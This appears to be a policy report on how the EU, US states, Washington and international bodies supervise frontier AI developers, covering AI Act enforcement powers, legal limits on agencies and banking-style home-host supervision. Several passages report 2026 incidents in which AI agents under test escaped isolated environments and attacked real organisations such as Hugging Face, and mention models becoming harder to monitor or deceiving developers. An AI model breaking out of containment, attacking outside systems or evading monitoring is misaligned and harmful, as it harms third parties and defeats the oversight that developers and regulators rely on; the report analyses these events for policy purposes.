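Zenner and Koomen apply AMLA's ratio of about ten people per firm to four areas of work and estimate a total staff of 470: 70 for gatekeepers, 180 for online safety, 140 for AI models and data, and 80 for "democratic integrity". They count a company like Google in every area. About 350 people would come from the Commission's enforcement units, but that figure is based on the units' planned size, which is larger than their current size.

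The Commission would keep the power to decide which companies are gatekeepers and which AI models pose systemic risks. This makes the agency easier to defend in court, but a foreign government could still bargain with the Commission by asking it not to designate a company, rather than to drop a case.

De Streel and Meyers would give their European Digital Agency the widest remit. The heads of national regulators would take part in its main decisions, as they do in banking supervision. That gives governments a way to promote their own firms' interests, though the other countries could outvote one that tried to protect a company. An executive board of full-time members, as at AMLA, is further removed from national interests. De Streel and Meyers also discuss dividing the Commission into a political executive, a regulator and an agency for the single market, or at least giving enforcement a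 separate team.

Calling any of these bodies an agency would not make it independent. Zenner and Koomen would have the Commission propose a chair, Parliament examine the candidate and the member states appoint them. They would exclude anyone who holds political office or a senior Commission post, and allow the chair to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they can no longer do the job. The agency would also keep its supervisory fees. These safeguards would protect the agency from politicians, but they would also make it harder for voters to influence a body with power over products that millions of people use.

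Bertuzzi reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that the Commission and national capitals have previously opposed such an agency. Neither wants to give up powers, and member states do not want to pay for a costly new body.

### What an agency may decide

In its 1958 Meroni judgment, the Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scrap metal scheme that charged levies on steel companies. The Italian company Meroni challenged a demand for payment and won.

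The Court relaxed this limit in 2014, in the Short Selling case. EU legislators had allowed ESMA, the EU's securities markets agency, to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that this gave an agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only if there was a threat to markets or financial stability with cross-border effects and national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately. The courts could also review what ESMA did.

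Bruegel concludes from this ruling and from the creation of AMLA that agencies may now have considerable enforcement powers. But the Court still relied on Meroni in June 2024, in a case about the forced sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. An EU agency had drawn up the plan for the sale, but the Court held that the plan became binding only once the Commission had endorsed it.

An AI agency could therefore probably request information, test models and fine a developer for missing documents. The legal risk is greater when the agency has to judge whether a developer has done enough to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Bruegel considers the AI Act safer to delegate than the DMA because the AI Act works largely like a product safety law. But the most important part of the Act for frontier developers is the duty to reduce systemic risks, and Bruegel concedes that this duty may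 involve discretion.

Legislators could reduce the legal risk by setting detailed technical standards, leaving the agency less to decide. They could also require the Commission to approve the most serious orders, such as taking a model off the market. Commission approval would make these orders easier to defend in court, but it would bring back political influence in the cases where a foreign government would press hardest.

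### The reviews due in 2028 and 2029

Article 112 of the AI Act gives the EU two chances to reconsider who supervises frontier developers. By August 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029, it must assess the structure of enforcement, including whether the EU needs an agency to correct any shortcomings.

The Commission will be judging whether to give up its own powers, much as it reviewed its own enforcement of the DMA. De Streel and Meyers suggest a greater role for the European Court of Auditors in evaluating EU laws, and this decision would be a good first case. The auditors do not enforce the AI Act, so they would lose no powers if an agency took over its enforcement.

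Even after a favourable review, an agency would take years to set up. The Commission proposed AMLA in 2021, legislators adopted it in 2024, and it should be fully operational in 2028. On the same timetable, an AI agency proposed in August 2029 would be ready in about 2036. Zenner and Koomen want to start sooner, with a detailed plan ready before the reviews arrive. Until legislators agree on a plan, the AI Office remains part of the Commission, and the commissioners who negotiate with Washington also have a say in decisions about American AI developers.

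## How the EU supervises frontier developers now

The AI Office's powers over a frontier developer depend on whether a case concerns a general-purpose model or an AI system built on one, such as ChatGPT. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models, while national authorities supervise most systems. The original Act was less clear about who supervises a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model, and legislators settled that question in July 2026.

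### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, gives the AI Office exclusive competence for any AI system whose provider, or another company in the provider's corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office also has exclusive competence for AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026).

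| Product or user | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that developed the model | AI Office |
| An AI system built into a very large platform, such as Grok on X | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that an unrelated company builds on the model | National authority |
| The model developer's own AI system for a medical device | National authority |
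| An employer that uses another company's chatbot | National authority |
| An AI system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The medical device is one of several exceptions. National authorities still supervise a developer's own system if it is related to a product under EU safety law or helps to run critical infrastructure. They also supervise systems for the administration of justice and some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Many of these areas already have specialised supervisors. The exceptions don't cover AI systems on very large platforms.

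The ban on sexualised deepfakes shows how supervision is now divided. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that are meant to produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or that foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. Only the AI Office can enforce this ban against the provider of Grok. A national authority would enforce it against the provider of an app like Clothoff, unless that provider had also developed the general-purpose model the app runs on.

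ChatGPT now comes under the AI Office by both routes. The Commission brought it under the DSA's stricter rules on 31 August 2026, after it passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). The preamble to the AI Omnibus treats the risk assessments and audits required by the DSA as the starting point for supervising such services under the AI Act. But it allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission's DSA team and the AI Office could therefore each investigate ChatGPT but need OpenAI's consent to use each other's evidence.

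### The missing national authorities

By early 2026, months after the deadline, only nine of the 27 member states had officially named their authorities and ten more were in the process, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. When enforcement began in August, the Commission still noted in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on member states properly designating and equipping their authorities.

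The countries have also chosen very different structures. France planned to involve 14 existing bodies, while Poland and Lithuania each chose a single body. Poland's draft law of February 2026 would create a new commission but leave its staff and budget with the Ministry of Digital Affairs, so the commission would be less independent than it looks.

The delay does limited harm for now, because the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are the largest part of the national authorities' work, to December 2027 and August 2028. But the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot has applied since August 2026. If a company unrelated to the model's developer builds the chatbot on a frontier model, a national authority has to enforce that duty, and some countries may not have an authority ready.

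### From a request for information to a fine

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its preferred first tool, and may use its formal powers if these talks don't resolve its concerns. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance documents, and the developer must supply them. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself.

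The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which would allow them to run a copy. They can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a developer could watch tests running on its own machines. Officials would need enough technical skill to check that the logging was off.

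When the Commission appoints outside evaluators, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them, which is probably unavoidable in such a small field. Evaluators must declare their interests, and the developer can object to an evaluator.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its obligations or reduce a serious risk. In the most extreme cases, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, which lets companies settle a case by promising changes, without a finding that they broke the law. The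 Commission can reopen a case if the developer breaks its commitments.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures on the basis of an apparent violation, and can keep a model off the market. This could be a quick remedy, but it may be legally vulnerable because the power is in the Commission's own implementing regulation, and the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. A developer might argue that the Commission had given itself a power that only legislators could grant.

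Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file. Under Article 101, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies to any developer with a turnover above 500 million euros. That percentage is lower than the maximum under the GDPR (4%), the DSA (6%) or the Digital Markets Act (10%).

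The EU's newest supervisory system sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case against a model developer, although the EU is now adding such deadlines to the GDPR. It also has no target like the DMA's 12 months. The Commission only has to impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and time spent in the EU courts does not count.

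The AI Office has some stronger powers over AI systems than over models. If it suspects a violation involving a system it supervises, it can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. It can also charge the company for the cost of dealing with violations, although the AI Act has no general supervisory fee.

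Christoph does not list inspections among the powers over models. Officials could therefore search OpenAI's Dublin office over a suspected violation by ChatGPT, but apparently not over one that concerned only the underlying model. The AI Omnibus lets them use what they collect for any purpose under the AI Act, so a search about ChatGPT might still produce evidence about the model.

### Who can press the Commission to act

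Under the AI Act, independent experts, national authorities and companies can bring a problem to the Commission, but none of them can take over a case that the Commission does not pursue.

The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). No more than three may come from any one country. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority and must contain the relevant facts and a justification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission may then request information, evaluate the model or require measures. It may also classify the model as having systemic risk, which places stricter duties on its developer.

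An alert allows the Commission to act but doesn't oblige it to. It would still be awkward for the Commission to ignore most of its own expert panel, especially if the alert became public.

National authorities can ask the panel for help with their own cases, under rules published on EUR-Lex. They send their requests through the AI Office and may have to pay the experts. This could help a small country that cannot afford its own specialists, although it gives the AI Office one more task.

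Under Article 88, a national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over models when the authority needs this to do its own work, but the article sets no deadline for an answer. The AI Omnibus has a stronger rule for AI systems. If a national authority has good reasons to suspect a violation by a system the AI Office supervises, it can submit a reasoned request. The AI Office then has four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't.

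This goes further than the DMA, under which member states cannot make the Commission open a case or explain why it has not acted on a suspected violation. A written refusal gives the national authority something specific to dispute. But the AI Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish only its decisions on commitments and violations, not its refusals, so outsiders may never learn that an authority asked. A country that has not named an official contact point may also be unable to use the procedure, because it must submit its request through one.

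Even four months is a long time to wait when a product is dangerous. Only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act's rules against systems like ChatGPT, so a national authority worried about one would have to wait or find a suitable power in another law.

Individuals have fewer options. They can complain to the AI Office about a chatbot it supervises, but the special channel for complaints about models is reserved for companies that build products on them. Someone who works with a developer can use a separate whistleblower tool. This may prove the most useful of these channels, since employees knew about the summer's incidents before anyone in Brussels did.

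### What signing the code of practice changes

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific commitments that developers can voluntarily sign up to.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Every developer must comply with the AI Act whether or not it signed the code. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more, and that other developers should expect more requests for information and will have to give more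 detail.

This is a sensible way to ration scarce staff, but it assumes that signing is evidence of how a company behaves. Both developers that the Commission has questioned about the summer's incidents are signatories. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others raise the related problem that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing power a developer used or how a model did in an evaluation.

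### August to December 2026

Before August, the Commission depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to give access to its Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

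OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before disclosing them publicly, as Euronext reported around the end of July. One official said the Commission would consider whether it needed to follow up more formally.

Press reports disagree about when the Commission first sent requests and who received them. Distinguishing the general requests made in August from the later questions about the incidents resolves most of the contradictions.

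The AI Office sent the general requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their stricter duties. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

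The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Its tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports.

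Her description is probably slightly imprecise, because the AI Office would have had no reason to add questions for only some recipients if all of them had models with systemic risk. The count of more than 30 recipients comes from the press. If it is right, the AI Office wrote to more than twice as many companies as the 10 to 14 model developers that Zenner and Koomen estimated.

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring of how people use them. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

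The questions about the incidents came later, and October is the best date for them, though it rests on press reports. Stanciuc dates the requests to October, and Euronews reported on the day of the Dublin speech that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen did not name the companies in Dublin, but a Commission spokesperson has since confirmed that both received requests and replied.

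In November the Commission was seeking more detail. A spokesperson said it had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These may have been new questions or a fuller account of the October requests.

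On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings. The Commission has not announced a decision and could still drop them.

### Does the AI Act cover accidents during tests?

If the Commission opens proceedings, it will first have to show that the AI Act applies. Article 2 exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

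Lawyers cited by Constantin say that this puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Their argument is strong, because the AI Act works largely like a product safety law, and such laws mostly apply when a product goes on sale. There is also a practical argument for excluding testing, since developers who can be fined for what goes wrong in a safety test may run fewer dangerous tests or say less about the results.

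By contrast, the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The violation would then be a developer's poor preparation for the test, and the break-in would be evidence of it.

Article 55 supports the Commission's position because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. Defenders of the exemption could answer that developers keep working on a model after release, so the duty might apply only then.

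How the rules apply therefore depends largely on whether the models the companies were testing were already on the market. According to Soares, two OpenAI models powered the agent that attacked Hugging Face. An exemption for testing before release hardly fits a model that was already on the market. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have to rely on the broad reading of Article 55 or show that the developer's general risk assessment was inadequate for its released models too.

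The exception for real-world tests may not apply here. The agents did attack real organisations, but the AI Act uses the term for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant to keep its agent in an isolated environment. It would be odd, though, if losing control of a test protected a developer better than planning to run it in the open.

On the wording alone, the Commission has a reasonable case for models that were already on the market and a weaker one for unreleased models. Only the EU courts can settle the question.

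Timing could cause another dispute. Both companies disclosed their incidents in July 2026, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The duties for models released since August 2025 already applied, but a company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. The Commission could avoid this argument by showing that the poor risk assessment or security continued after 2 August.

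National authorities enforcing the same law would have faced the same exemption, so central supervision did not cause any of these problems. But national authorities might have interpreted the exemption differently, and a developer could have waited years for a single answer. Even if the exemption applies, laws on hacking and data protection still cover the break-ins, because the AI Act does not excuse researchers from other laws.

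### How much four months can show

Central supervision has so far avoided an argument like the one after OpenAI's move to Dublin. OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to wait for countries to settle who would lead, and neither could change its supervisor under the AI Act by opening an office in another country. A single authority wrote to companies on three continents 22 days after its enforcement powers began. A group of 27 national enforcers, many of which did not yet exist, would have been very unlikely to do this so soon.

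Sending requests is easier than finishing a case, and experience with other EU laws shows that an early start is a poor predictor of when a case will end. The Commission opened its first DMA cases 18 days after gatekeepers had to comply, and two of those cases took 28 months. It opened its first DSA case about four months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms, and fined X two years later. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, it will have started about as fast as it did under the DSA.

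The Commission did not respond to the incidents especially quickly. It knew about them by the end of July, and the best available evidence suggests it sent its specific questions in October. It was still gathering information when California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Commission's exclusive power over models did not make it faster than California, though it may have been right to wait, given the doubts about the exemption.

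The most important powers also remain untested after four months. In late November, the groups behind the open letter were still asking the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. An evaluation with access to a model's weights would reveal much more about the AI Office's technical skill than a questionnaire does. The office has only about 70 people in its two main enforcement teams.

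There is also little evidence on independence. Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Requests for information create some work for OpenAI and Anthropic but cost them no money, so they give Washington little reason to retaliate. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would put the Commission under much more pressure.

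Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that called for early use of the powers, expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The AI Office has instead begun by questioning many developers, which helps it see who is complying but leaves less time for each one. The two companies it has questioned most closely had both reported their incidents voluntarily, so it is still unclear whether the AI Office could uncover an incident that a developer wanted to hide.

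## Developers based outside Europe: home authorities, host authorities and international proposals

The ECB is the home authority for most of the large banks it supervises. Deutsche Bank has its headquarters in Frankfurt and BNP Paribas in Paris, so the ECB can reach their managers and the records of their worldwide business. The AI Office is in the same position with Mistral AI, which is based in Paris. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of their staff, computers and unreleased models in the United States. The EU is a host authority for these companies, meaning that it supervises foreign firms that do business in its territory, even when all 27 countries act through one office.

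A host authority can set conditions for access to its market. The Commission, for example, can demand a model's weights, fine the developer or order the model off the EU market. But it has no right to send inspectors to San Francisco, and a developer can leave Europe rather than comply.

When a foreign bank leaves Europe, most of the risk it poses to European savers ends, but an AI model withdrawn from the European market can still escape from a test in California and attack a server in Europe. For accidents of this kind, the EU depends on the developer's home supervisor.

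### How bank supervisors divide the work

Bank supervisors have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. In 1974 the German bank Herstatt failed with unfinished currency trades abroad, and the central banks of the largest economies set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee agreed on a division of work, known as the Concordat, in 1975 and revised it in 1983.

Under the Concordat, no foreign office of a bank should escape supervision, and the division of duties depends on the office's legal form. A branch is part of the parent bank, so the home authority is mainly responsible for checking that it is solvent. A subsidiary is a separate company under local law, so the home and host authorities share that responsibility. The host takes the lead on liquidity because it knows the local market. Since 1983 the home authority has also been expected to examine the group's worldwide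 business as a whole, which is known as consolidated supervision.

For a large international bank, the home authority normally chairs a college of supervisors, in which the main host authorities exchange information and plan joint work. Unlike an ECB joint team, a college is made up of separate supervisors, and usually none can outvote another. But for banks with subsidiaries in several member states, EU law gives home and host authorities four months to agree on capital requirements, and the European Banking Authority can settle a dispute.

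Supervisors also sign memoranda of understanding, usually not legally binding, that set out what they will tell each other and how they will keep it confidential. A home authority with bad news about a bank has a reason to delay passing it on, because a worried host authority may stop money from leaving the local subsidiary.

A similar division for AI would leave training, security and internal testing to the home authority, and the effects of a model's use to the host authority. The comparison with banking fails in one respect, because a bank's subsidiary has its own capital, which the host can inspect and keep in the country, while OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary provides a service that depends on models developed in the United States.

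### BCCI, a bank without an effective home authority

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Abedi ran the group largely from London, and it came to operate in about 70 countries.

Luxembourg's supervisor was nominally in charge of much of BCCI, but about 98% of the business was outside Luxembourg, and the holding company was not a bank. The Bank of England saw the London branches and relied on Luxembourg for the rest. Until 1987 the two main banks had different auditors. BCCI could move loans and losses between the two banks, and it hid the losses with fictitious loans and with deposits that it never recorded.

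In the late 1980s supervisors from several countries formed a college for BCCI. They could pool what they knew, but none of them could see the whole group. In 1991 the Bank of England commissioned a report from the auditors Price Waterhouse, which described massive fraud. On 5 July authorities in several countries closed the bank's offices.

The gap between authorities was only one of the causes. Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry in 1992 also criticised the Bank of England for failing to pursue the warnings it had received. An authority that considers itself only a host can easily assume that another authority is supervising the firm.

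In response, the Basel Committee issued minimum standards in 1992. Under these standards, a capable home authority should supervise every international bank as a whole and have the right to collect information from its foreign offices. The home and host authorities should both consent before the bank opens an office abroad. If the host authority finds that these conditions are not met, it can restrict the bank or refuse it entry. In 1995 the EU also required banks to have their head office in the country where they are registered.

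Frontier developers are not scattered across countries as BCCI was. One country's authorities could in practice examine nearly all of OpenAI, but American authorities do not necessarily have the legal right to do so.

### California and New York

California comes closest to being a home supervisor. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who raise concerns.

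SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California can therefore get information about internal models without the dispute over research and testing that the Commission faces. But the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. As enacted, it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers.

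New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
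| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

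The maximum fine for Alphabet under the AI Act would be thousands of times larger than California's, which is $1 million. California has better access to information than the Commission but much weaker penalties. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign authorities. How California uses the law therefore matters to other countries, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

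### Washington's attempts to override the states

For more than a year, US federal politicians tried to stop state AI laws before they had a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes two failed attempts in Congress, including this one. President Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" federal standard in a December 2025 executive order, and the White House published its framework for one in March 2026.

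In June 2026 a bipartisan group led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It could have displaced all three state frontier laws (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The group introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act in July. A Senate draft that followed in September would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

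*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
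| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would cover models that companies use only internally and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, so they would not start until autumn 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in spring 2027.

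### States or Washington

Americans are debating federal and state AI rules much as Europeans are debating central and national supervision. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is useful only if it replaces the states' rules, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, argued that California and New York should not set AI policy for the whole country, and counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills.

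Thierer's complaint about California resembles those about Ireland, another small part of a large market that hosts the biggest companies, although Ireland's critics consider it too lenient rather than too strict. Unlike Ireland under the one-stop-shop, California has no exclusive competence, so New York can act without waiting for it.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe their bill as a minimum that states may exceed (Office of Rep. Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the Republican among them, wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

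The argument that state laws create a patchwork is fairly weak for frontier models. Only three states have frontier AI laws, and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) also uses California's thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars to define catastrophic risk. This is some evidence that states can try out rules that a central legislator later adopts. The patchwork argument is stronger for AI laws in general, where a small company may face dozens of unrelated requirements. California evidently values uniform rules within its own borders, because SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

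A federal override would also be risky before the federal government had enough staff to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed federal check on new models would bind developers only to the extent that the responsible agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

### Testing without powers to sanction

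That agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan,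 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The federal government has other ways to pressure a developer. The Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The federal government can apparently stop a model, then, even though no law sets out when a model is safe enough. A host authority therefore learns little from such a decision about whether to allow the same model.

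Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before their release. It is part of a government department and cannot fine a developer, compel it to hand over a model or block a release. Britain is also partly a home country, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Voluntary testing can produce results quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Ireland's data protection authority had reviewed the same product before its EU launch, but the authority's questions were about personal data.

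Developers may be more open with testers who can't punish them, and they have a commercial interest in learning about flaws before customers do. Voluntary testing works less well when acting on a finding would delay a profitable model, because the developer can ignore the advice or give the testers less access next time. A supervisor with enforcement powers could use the results of voluntary tests, but developers who expected the institutes to pass everything on to Brussels might show them less.

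### International proposals

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government testing bodies. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and Christoph reports that they are developing shared evaluation methods and documentation standards. If they succeed, the AI Office could use the results of a British test instead of repeating it. But the network has no right to inspect a developer and cannot make one member share confidential results with another. China, where DeepSeek is based, was not a founding member.

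Canada wants a new global body called the Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with his international counterparts in September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he called for the board to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

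The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair. That board agrees on standards, reviews how its members apply them and monitors risks, but it cannot fine a bank or overrule a national supervisor. A technology board with similar powers could notice that no country was checking a certain risk, but it would need a national authority to examine the company.

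The EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and voters' anger at technology companies will make an agreement more likely. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening to work with Congress but expects it to take time. A treaty could oblige countries to supervise their own developers and warn others of incidents, but it would not bind the main home authority unless the United States joined.

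The United States is the biggest obstacle to all of these plans. In September, 20 countries called for stronger AI oversight at the UN General Assembly, while the US government rejected any push to regulate, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026). But more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

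The EU could adopt one of the post-BCCI rules without a treaty. It could accept test results and incident reports from a home authority that it considers capable, and demand more evidence from developers that have no such supervisor. This would reward countries for supervising their own companies and save the AI Office some work. But the EU would have to judge whether American supervision was good enough, when the US government already treats European fines as a trade dispute.

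## One AI incident under four supervisory designs

An invented incident makes the supervisory systems easier to compare, because the facts stay the same and only the authority in charge changes.

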